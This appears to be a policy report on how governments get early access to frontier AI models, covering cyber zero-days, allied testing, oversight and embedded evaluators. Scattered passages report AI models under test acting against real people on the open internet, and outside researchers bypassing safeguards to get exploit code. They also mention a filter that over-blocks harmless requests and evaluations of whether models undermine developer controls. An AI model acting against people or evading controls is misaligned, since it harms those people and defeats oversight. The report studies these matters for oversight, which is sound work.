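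In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the American foundation that maintains this logging tool, which is built into software all over the world. China's industry ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

The evidence that Chinese spies use these reports is good but indirect. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how the ministry shares reports with other bodies, including a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, and it considered the rule a likely reason. Neither source publicly followed a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack. Hackers can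 also find zero-days themselves, so the increase may have other causes.

The American process covers flaws the government already knows about, whereas the Chinese rule requires companies to report the flaws they know about to the government. This large difference would shrink if American officials made reporting to Gold Eagle a condition of contracts or of early access to models.

The rule also complicates disclosure for testers outside China. When a British or American tester reports a flaw to a maker with operations in China, the maker may have to pass it to the ministry within two days. The tester should normally still report the flaw, because withholding it to keep it from the ministry would leave every user exposed. But the tester can include a proposed patch and, if the maker's lawyers agree that this is lawful, ask the maker to prepare the patch for release before the formal report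 is made and the two-day period begins.

### The request to narrow cryptography research

A weakness in an encryption method is harder to handle than a software bug, because no single vendor can fix it. Thousands of organisations have to replace the method, which can take years.

In July 2026, Anthropic chose to publish *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so cryptographers could study them without putting anyone's messages at risk.

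The companies handled their later discoveries more privately. VandeHei describes a joint statement on 5 December in which OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They did not say whether the two sets of weaknesses overlapped. Even so, two companies with comparable models made the same kind of discovery at about the same time, as we would expect if the higher rediscovery rate is correct.

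The discoveries and the NSA's public warning are established, but its request to the companies is less certain. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, describes a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the agency wanted both companies to pause the research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the NSA. Abdullahi (2026), in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research*, cites a Reuters account in which the agency was only considering limits. The NSA has not confirmed either version.

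If the reported terms are right, the NSA would see new results before almost anyone else, without needing access to a model. The government should make any such request in writing, with an end date. NIST's cryptographers should receive the same results on the same day as the NSA, because they set the standards that everyone else would have to replace.

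## Sharing access with allies, and how rivals respond

Other countries use the same encryption and much of the same software as the United States, so they also have a stake in which government sees a new model first. In 2026 the Trump administration twice cut allies off from new American models. It largely reversed both decisions within weeks, but by then allies knew that access could end without notice.

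### The June export directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected defenders. On 12 June it received a Commerce Department order to bar all foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls of its kind.

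The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to older and weaker models, including the small Haiku 4.5, and all of them completed it. The company had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could check its claim. The Commerce Department had a broader worry that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence users might get hold of the models, according to Reuters reporting cited in Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

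Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists UK AISI among the teams that attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. As Anthropic describes it, the directive had no exception for allies, so it barred British officials from a model they had just helped to test.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had promised US officials expanded early access to important new models, staff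 to work alongside their testers, and computing power.

Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored the model only to some of Project Glasswing's American members and was still discussing access for the other members with the government.

The dispute also affected OpenAI, which limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC, reports that both companies' lists of early partners now need government approval, although the White House calls participation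 voluntary. If CNBC's sources are right, an ally that wants a model early needs Washington's consent even when the developer is happy to share it.

### Britain loses and regains early access

Around the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Only American organisations got Mythos 5.1, but TechSpot notes that Fable 5.1, which anyone could buy, is the same underlying model with more restrictions. British testers could therefore study the public version, but they couldn't measure what the model would do for someone who got past its safeguards. They did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so Britain still had some access.

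On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All three had come out two days earlier, on the day President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations.

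According to some later accounts, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. But Anthropic had withheld it about three weeks before Politico's story, so either the request predated the story or the company had other reasons. A senior US official told Politico that testing at home first was "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests that the request predated the story.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a fair reason for caution with a model that can break into networks. If a partner lets such a model leak, it will do less damage to American systems if American agencies have already patched them. But testers who reach a model through the developer's servers have no copy to leak, and making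 them wait doesn't speed up any American repair. It could slow some down, since UK AISI finds weaknesses that developers then fix. The argument is stronger for delaying foreign companies that want to use a model than for delaying a foreign government that wants to test it.

American officials could have made a stronger case by citing UK AISI's accident in July, when models under test acted against real people on the open internet, but nobody has publicly connected the accident with the request. The institute has been open about what went wrong, and AISI (2026) notes that Anthropic also analysed the models' behaviour independently. A host government should expect the same openness from a partner and offer it in return.

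The Cabinet Office said publicly only that the institute was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied the Americans. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that UK AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment when Reuters asked them (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

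The best confirmation came a month later, when UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release. Neither government has published terms, so it is unclear whether Britain has regained equal access or has to wait for the Americans to finish testing.

The two governments still disagree about regulation. Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 next year to seek common international safety standards. A dispute over those standards could easily affect Britain's access to American models, because nothing made public prevents the White House from repeating its September request.

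### What each government brings

The United States has the developers, and the June directive showed how quickly it can stop them from serving foreigners. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to an American company. The United States also has nuclear expertise and intelligence on foreign hackers that it can build into tests.

Britain's main contribution is a testing body, UK AISI, with more money and staff than its American counterpart, CAISI. UK AISI also publishes results about American models, which CAISI has mostly stopped doing.

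A second team is most valuable if it works differently from the first. As a hypothetical example, suppose each institute would miss a particular serious weakness 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they run the same tests in the same way, they will tend to miss the same things, and the figure could stay close to 30%. Britain therefore shouldn't simply copy American tests.

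In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in Washington. They planned to develop tests together, exchange information and staff, and carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. By the end of that year they had also tested two unreleased models. Each institute ran its own tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Both found that they could routinely get round the safeguards. Because the two teams had used different methods, this result was more useful than one either could have produced alone.

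In September 2025 the governments signed a wider technology deal that included closer work between the institutes. That December, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the deal over trade disagreements. Cooperation on testing continued, and both governments' testers worked on Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026. But the suspension was an early sign that governments could use this cooperation as leverage in talks on other issues.

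In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco. Its first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with open weights, so the institutes didn't need the developer's permission. The exercise showed that small differences in how institutes run a test can change the score. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science" and made Britain its coordinator. The network is useful for comparing methods, but it gives its members no right to access unreleased models. RUSI lists it among several bodies that could develop standards for government access, but says none has yet taken on the task.

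### Five ways to share access

Reciprocity usually means giving a partner what it gives you. Britain can't do that here because it has no frontier developer of its own, and so no unreleased model to share. Instead, it has to offer skilled work, information, or a promise about models it may build later.

#### Simultaneous access

Both governments could receive a model on the same day. In return, Britain would send its findings to CAISI as soon as it confirmed them and let American testers use its simulated networks, such as Zero Energy. It would also promise the United States the same access to any British frontier model. This arrangement would give both teams the most time and keep their work independent.

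The arrangement is weak because the White House can end it with a phone call to the developers, as it apparently did in September. The agreement should therefore require either side to give written reasons and notice before suspending it, except in an emergency. The arrangement also makes developers support two teams in the busy weeks before a launch, and it doubles the number of people who can misuse what they learn. Both governments should accept the same ban on operational use, especially since British intelligence staff reportedly got Mythos through UK AISI.

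#### Staggered access with a fixed limit

The host could go first for a set number of days, after which the ally's access would start automatically. This option comes closest to meeting the official American reason for the September request. RUSI interprets Executive Order 14409 as putting the US government ahead of every other country, but the order's 30 days are too long for an ally to wait if the public launch follows soon after.

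A ten-day limit would leave the ally only slightly behind in capability. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of task a model can handle grows by only about 7% in ten days (2^(0.33/3.6) ≈ 1.07). The lost testing time matters much more. If the whole period before launch is 30 days, the ally would have 20 left, or about 14 working days. That is enough for useful cyber tests, but not for the months of repeated attacks and repairs that UK AISI carried out on OpenAI's biological safeguards.

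Staggered access can't work as planned if the host government overruns its time limit. American officials could ask for another week, and if the developer still launched on time, the ally would get no access before release. To prevent this, the ally's access should start on the agreed day even if the host hasn't finished.

#### Joint teams

British testers could join an American team and use the model under American control, so the United States would not have to send anything abroad. Britain would contribute people in exchange for access, which is a reasonable trade for CAISI because it is so short of staff.

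But the June directive also covered foreigners inside the United States. A British tester at CAISI's office would have lost access to Fable 5 along with colleagues in London. An agreement on joint teams would need a standing exemption from such orders for named allied testers.

A joint team also loses much of the benefit of a second opinion, because its members share methods and see one another's results early. The host could stop the whole team from publishing, just as the White House paused CAISI's reports. British members should at least be free to report to their own government and to record any disagreement.

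#### Sharing results without the model

The host could test the model alone and send its allies the results. An ally that mainly wants to know when to warn its hospitals may not need the model itself. Intelligence services often share conclusions this way while protecting their sources. RUSI draws on the same tradition when it recommends that governments get only as much access as they need, and for a limited time.

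The ally would share its own test results and threat reports in return. But it couldn't check what it received, and the host government could leave out a capability that its own hackers wanted to use. Letting the ally submit some tests and see the full transcripts would partly solve this.

Fudan's analysts point out that the Trump administration, in its June memorandum NSPM-11, told the secretary of state to work out how to share intelligence findings on foreign AI technology with allies. That provision doesn't cover American models, which allies depend on most.

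Sharing could also let an American agency keep a zero-day secret without review, because the Vulnerabilities Equities Process exempts flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding. Any memorandum between the institutes should prohibit this, and UK AISI should tell the software's maker about a flaw before it tells any government.

#### Mutual recognition of tests

Each government could accept the other's tests instead of repeating them. Developers would like this because they would have to support only one set of tests. But if the country that hosts the developers always tests first, the ally does nearly all the accepting. Dividing the work by subject would be fairer. For example, the United States could test for nuclear risks and Britain could test safeguards, and each would rely on the other's results.

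Recognition works badly if the tests aren't comparable, and the network's Llama exercise suggests that they often won't be. Recognition also means that only one team tests the model, so in the hypothetical example above, the chance of missing the weakness would rise from 9% back to 30%. Governments should probably use recognition only for routine tests of minor updates.

For a major new model, combining simultaneous and staggered access would probably work best. Both institutes would get the version with normal safeguards on the first day, because it will be released publicly anyway and both can help find jailbreaks. The United States would have the version without safeguards to itself for up to ten days. This would give American defenders the first look the White House asked for and still leave Britain time to find something useful.

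### Countries left out

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a testing body that American companies work with. Their banks and hospitals run the same software and face the same hackers as those in countries that do. According to Jones, Mythos prompted crisis meetings of finance ministers and central bankers when it appeared in the spring. Canada's finance minister said it was serious enough for all of them to pay attention.

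These countries may still get the public version. Customers in the United Arab Emirates could buy Fable 5.1 at launch, but Mythos 5.1 was only for American organisations, according to tbreak. The public version is a poor substitute because Fable's safeguards block much of the work that would help a defender search for flaws.

The European Union has the legal power to demand access but does not get the same cooperation from developers. RUSI notes that companies are reluctant to share models with the AI Office because it is a regulator. European leaders met Trump and AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in June, but the meeting produced no commitment on access.

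Governments that can't rely on American models may try to build their own. The European Commission has announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes more computing infrastructure for frontier AI. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK say they will design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Europe already wanted more independence before the June directive, but the directive gave supporters of these plans a strong example of the danger of relying on American models. American companies understand that they could lose business. In 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services.

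Announcing a model is much easier than keeping up with the frontier. RUSI doubts that many countries can become fully independent. If Britain or the EU succeeded, it would have an unreleased model to trade for early access to American ones. It would also face the same problem of keeping testers separate from military users, and the defence contractors in the British project would make that harder.

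Chinese open-weight models offer countries a quicker way to avoid depending on foreign governments for access. A country can download one, run it on its own computers and keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides later. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

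A defender can be better off with a model that is four to seven months old than with one that an export order might switch off during an attack. But the defender will then always face the newest attacks with an older tool. Using Chinese models also gives a country no say in how their developers test them. RUSI warns that tighter American control could therefore increase China's influence. That seems likely if the cut-offs continue, although price and convenience would draw many users to Chinese models anyway.

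The simplest way for the United States to help excluded countries is to share test results. It could warn every government before a dangerous model comes out and list the software to patch first. This would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to hand over the model.

### How Chinese analysts read the June documents

Yao Xu and five colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published their analysis on 24 June, when the export controls were still in force. They think the Trump administration still wants companies to innovate quickly, but also wants to see new capabilities earlier and have more control over who uses them. They do not see this as a turn from deregulation to regulation.

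Some analysts read Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11 as parts of one system. The order covers testing before release and access for trusted partners, and the memorandum then brings the models quickly into military and intelligence work. On this reading, a company's access to advanced models will depend increasingly on its security record and its relations with the US government. Allies that accept American standards would have access, while countries in the Global South and developers of open-source models could be shut out. The analysts therefore expect the spread of frontier AI to follow political blocs.

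The link between the two documents is weaker than this suggests, since neither mentions the other. But the reading is understandable, because no public rule separates them and newspapers had already reported the NSA's offensive work. The Fudan article notes that Mythos Preview is valuable for cyber operations and that the NSA kept using it while foreigners were barred from the newer models.

The article predicts that other major powers will watch the American program and adjust their own policies, which could create "competitive pressure to catch up". It warns that faster analysis could lead commanders to mistake a minor clash for a deliberate signal, and notes that military AI has no equivalent of the crisis channels that exist for nuclear weapons. It does not claim that escalation is inevitable.

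This is the view of one university group writing for the public, and its call for more inclusive global governance matches Beijing's usual position. Chinese generals and intelligence officers may think quite differently, and they have more reason to assume the worst.

### Do secret head starts make conflict more likely?

In international relations, a security dilemma occurs when one country's efforts to protect itself frighten a rival into arming. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Early access to a strong hacking model comes close to meeting both conditions. Attackers may benefit first from such models, and a foreign government can't see whether the NSA is patching American networks or searching Chinese ones.

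The timing could add to rivals' fear, because they can work out that an agency has a reason to use its new zero-days quickly. If they can guess the launch date, they may treat the month before every major American release as dangerous and hack American networks in advance to find out what is coming.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. A cyberattack rarely destroys the victim's ability to respond, so neither side gains much by striking first in a crisis. Intelligence services also routinely break into each other's networks without starting a war. The greater danger is an intrusion into a system that controls weapons or warns of an attack, because the victim might not be able to tell whether the intruder meant to spy or to disable the system.

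The evidence that early access encourages an AI race is weaker. Chinese companies and officials already had strong commercial and military reasons to catch up, and giving the US government an extra 30 days probably adds little to those reasons. Chinese hackers also don't need early access to use American AI. In late 2025, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. No public evidence shows that China is speeding up its own program because of the June order. The export directive probably did more to encourage rivals, because it gave every foreign customer a reason to want an alternative.

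Secrecy about the rules of access makes the fear worse and protects very little. Newspapers reported the offensive work with Mythos within two months of the model's announcement, while any limits on such work stayed hidden, so China learned the most alarming part of the program and nothing that might have reassured it. Publishing the rules on use would help here too. Chinese officials would doubt them, but they could point to a specific rule when raising a suspected breach with Washington.

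## Checking whether access was used as agreed

Publishing a rule doesn't show whether officials follow it, so someone has to compare what an agency did with a model against what it agreed to do. Nobody in a position to make that comparison can both see all the evidence and discuss it publicly. Classification hides the most important facts: the contents of the agency's requests, the systems it targeted with the model, and the flaws it found. A reviewer with a security clearance may be able to read those records but usually can't describe them in public.

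### Who could check

A developer can check the logs on its own servers, but it learns much less about classified work, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon. Anthropic's engineers inside the NSA may know more, but people with clearances can't pass secrets to managers who lack them. A developer that notices a breach may keep quiet because the government agency involved could be a large customer or have a say in when the next model goes on sale.

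Inspectors general investigate US departments and agencies from within, and they can demand records and interview staff. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine CAISI, and the NSA's has staff cleared to read classified logs. Inspectors general can recommend changes but not order them, and the defence secretary can stop some investigations on national security grounds. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone, so an inspector general now has reason to be cautious about investigating a program the White House cares about.

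An inspector also needs rules to judge conduct against. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security came with a framework that banned some uses, marked others as high-impact and set minimum steps for managing the risks. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, points out that NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum and offered no equivalent framework. Unless the unpublished August framework sets such rules, an inspector who found that an agency had used a test model against a foreign network might struggle to name a rule the agency had broken.

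The intelligence committees in Congress oversee the NSA and receive classified briefings, and the armed services committees must be told of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. But members depend heavily on what agencies tell them. Senator Warner, a senior member of the intelligence committee, apparently based his disputed account of Mythos on a conversation with the NSA's director rather than test records. CAISI's work is also hard to follow. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

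Courts act only when somebody sues, and the target of a secret intrusion rarely knows it has a case. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had spied on them or was about to. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews some spying inside the United States, but no judge approves the NSA's hacking of a ministry abroad. Litigation is still a good way to reveal facts. The public knows Anthropic's terms for defence customers because the company sued the Pentagon.

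British judges review some hacking by intelligence agencies. GCHQ needs a warrant for much of this work, and under a 2016 law a judicial commissioner must approve the minister's decision to issue one. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the judicial commissioners, also inspects the agencies' records, publishes annual reports and oversees GCHQ's decisions on whether to disclose software flaws.

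Parliament's oversight is more divided. The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers, oversees GCHQ and can see secret material. UK AISI is a civilian body, so it mostly answers to ordinary Commons committees, which normally can't see such material. If intelligence staff use a model through the institute, the Intelligence and Security Committee and a Commons committee could each assume that the other is checking how they use it.

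So far, MPs have asked more about the companies than about the government's use of their models. In a September letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient, but not how officials use the models they receive. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer of 3 December, confirms that UK AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". It doesn't give the terms of access, but the question hadn't asked for them.

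An allied tester can repeat a measurement and notice if the host's report left out one of the model's abilities, but it can't see what the host's spies did with the model. It also may not want to accuse a government that controls the tester's access. The remaining option is an outside auditor, but there seems to be no public record of one checking how either government used its pre-release access. AI companies, however, have recently begun letting outsiders inspect them.

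### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can study its internal records as well as its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the company's use of AI.

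Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the team's access as "employee-like". The company also says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a developer they assess. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers supply access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

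Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can cut them heavily, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

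Inside access proved useful when METR compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic document. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor could compare an agency's public account of its tests with its internal records in the same way.

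The redactions led to a dispute with Parliament. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December because the missing material could help other developers. The letter, White (2026), *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial secrecy is a reason to keep the material from the public but not from a committee. An intelligence agency could make a stronger case for secrecy than Anthropic did, so an access agreement should name the committee that will get the full record.

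OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
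- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the program falls far short of that. None of the assessors can read staff messages on Slack. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations.

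The rules on publication are less restrictive. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

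Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to that committee.

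### Which terms suit a government tester

The right to tell readers what is missing would work well here too. For example, CAISI could say, without revealing any of the evidence, that officials had removed the evidence for two of its five conclusions. It could also publish how many requests for access a developer or another agency had refused. An unredacted copy should go to a committee outside the agency, such as the congressional intelligence committees or Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee.

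OpenAI has promised not to redact findings merely because they are unfavourable. A similar promise would matter even more in government. US rules already forbid officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the agency that would be embarrassed often decides what to classify. An outside reviewer should be able to challenge those decisions.

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Government testers need rules on both, since they may move to a developer or an offensive unit.

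Other terms would need to change. A ban on publishing results about unreleased models would keep a pre-release tester from publishing its findings, so the ban should end when the model is released. Anthropic's right to redact anything non-public would cover almost all of a classified program. Someone has to vet reviewers who will read secrets, but the agency under review shouldn't choose them.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. That delay is reasonable for a jailbreak, but if assessors find that an agency misused a model, there may be nothing to patch, and waiting would mostly help the agency.

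Also, no law requires the companies to keep these evaluators. An auditor who might have to report an intelligence agency needs a right of entry that the agency can't withdraw, preferably one set out in a statute.

### Six questions and four cases

The questions below are for judging access that a government describes as safety testing.

1. Does the recipient lack an operational mission? The answer should take account of borrowed specialists as well as permanent staff.
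2. Do findings reach whoever can fix the problem by a deadline? Without a date, nobody can tell a slow report from a deliberate secret.
3. Does access end or narrow on a fixed date? The date has to cover stored exploits and copies of the weights as well as logins.
4. Can someone independent review use? That person must be able to read the logs and must not work for whoever directs the tests.
5. Can a result change the release? It can if the developer has agreed beforehand which results would mean a delay or stronger safeguards.
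6. Can other qualified testers check the result? They need the method, and either the same model or a full record of the runs. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, as saying that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access.

| Question | CAISI's agreements | UK AISI's access | Executive Order 14409 window | NSA's use of Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operational mission? | Mostly: CAISI has none, but NSA specialists can take part | Mostly: a civilian body, but intelligence staff reportedly got Mythos through it | No: "the Federal Government" can include spies and soldiers | No: the NSA spies as well as defends |
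| Findings reach a fixer by a deadline? | Some quick reports in 2025; deadline unknown | Frequent reports in 2025; deadline unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fixed end date? | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: 30 days at most before partners get the model, but no stated duty to give it up | Unknown |
| Independent review? | Possible through Commerce's inspector general; state of the logs unknown | Possible through Parliament; state of the logs unknown | Unknown: detailed logs reported, but no named reader | Possible in secret, through the NSA's inspector general and Congress |
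| Can it change the release? | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | The order gives no power to block; informal pressure possible | Doesn't apply: this is use, not a release test |
| Can others check? | Rarely, since most public reports stopped | Partly: it publishes results, but others need access to repeat them | Unknown | No published results to check |

The two civilian bodies do best, mainly because of what they are and how they have behaved, much less because of any terms they have published. The order's window does worse than CAISI's agreements because the order also gives other agencies access, even though CAISI might do some of the testing under both.

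Counting the "yes" answers is a poor way to rank the cases, because very different arrangements can get the same total. Suppose a civilian tester's access ends on day 30 and an outside judge reads its logs, but the tester never tells the developer anything. Suppose also that a spy agency reports every jailbreak within a day, can delay a launch and lets allies check its results, but keeps the model indefinitely with nobody reviewing its use. Both score three out of six, although the civilian tester's arrangement prevents misuse without making any model safer. The spy agency's arrangement does make models safer, but it leaves the agency free to use them against anyone.

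A bad answer to one question can also cancel a good answer to another. For example, an end date achieves little if the agency has already copied the weights. An answer of "unknown" isn't worth half a point, because any undisclosed terms might be strict, or there might be none. The NSA's poor answers aren't evidence of a breach, since there is no public sign that it promised to use Mythos only for testing.

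Someone worried mainly that early access gives the government a head start should first check the recipient's mission and the independent reviewer. If both are unknown, they should treat that as a reason to withhold the version without safeguards. Someone who mainly wants safer models should first ask when findings are due and how they will affect the release.

### Warning signs

Reviewers rarely see an agency misusing its access while it is happening. They are more likely to find something unusual in the records afterward, and most unusual records have an innocent explanation.

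| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Access outlasts the test | The developer sent a newer version and testers are repeating their runs | A written extension that lists the runs |
| Findings never reach the developer | The tests found nothing, or the developer already knew | A dated log of findings, including nil results |
| Use far exceeds the test plan | Longer runs give a truer picture of what the model can do | Token counts set beside the plan |
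| Testers keep requesting current versions of foreign software | American agencies or companies run it too | The record of who approved each file, and why |
| An agency asks a software maker to delay a patch | Several makers need to release the same fix together | The written request and the makers' replies |
| A tester moves to an offensive unit | Few people have the right skills | Proof that makers had fixed the flaws the tester saw |
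| Public reports stop | The details would help attackers | Whether harmless summaries stopped as well |

A single sign of misuse is weak evidence. Suppose that officials misuse access in 5% of arrangements, and that they keep access after the test ends in 80% of those arrangements and 30% of the others. Finding that access continued after the test would then raise the probability of misuse from 5% to about 12%, because (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.12. A second sign with the same rates, if it is independent of the first, would raise the probability to about 27%. That would justify opening the sealed logs but not accusing anyone.

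The halt to most of CAISI's reports is a real example of the last sign in the table. The innocent explanation only partly fits, because harmless summaries seem to have stopped along with the technical details.

### Would outside checks expose sources and methods?

Intelligence agencies protect their sources and methods, the people and techniques that supply their information. They can fairly object that every extra reviewer could leak, as Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance, did. A log of classified test questions might reveal what the government knows about a foreign weapon, and a rival who saw a list of the programs an agency searched could learn where to expect an attack.

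The objection that records would expose secrets is much stronger for operations than for evaluations. Testing a model on a simulated network doesn't require an informant or hidden access to a foreign ministry's computers. If the records of an evaluation would expose a spying operation, officials have probably used the model for more than evaluation. The main exceptions are tests built on secret knowledge, such as questions about nuclear weapons or the techniques of a particular foreign hacking unit.

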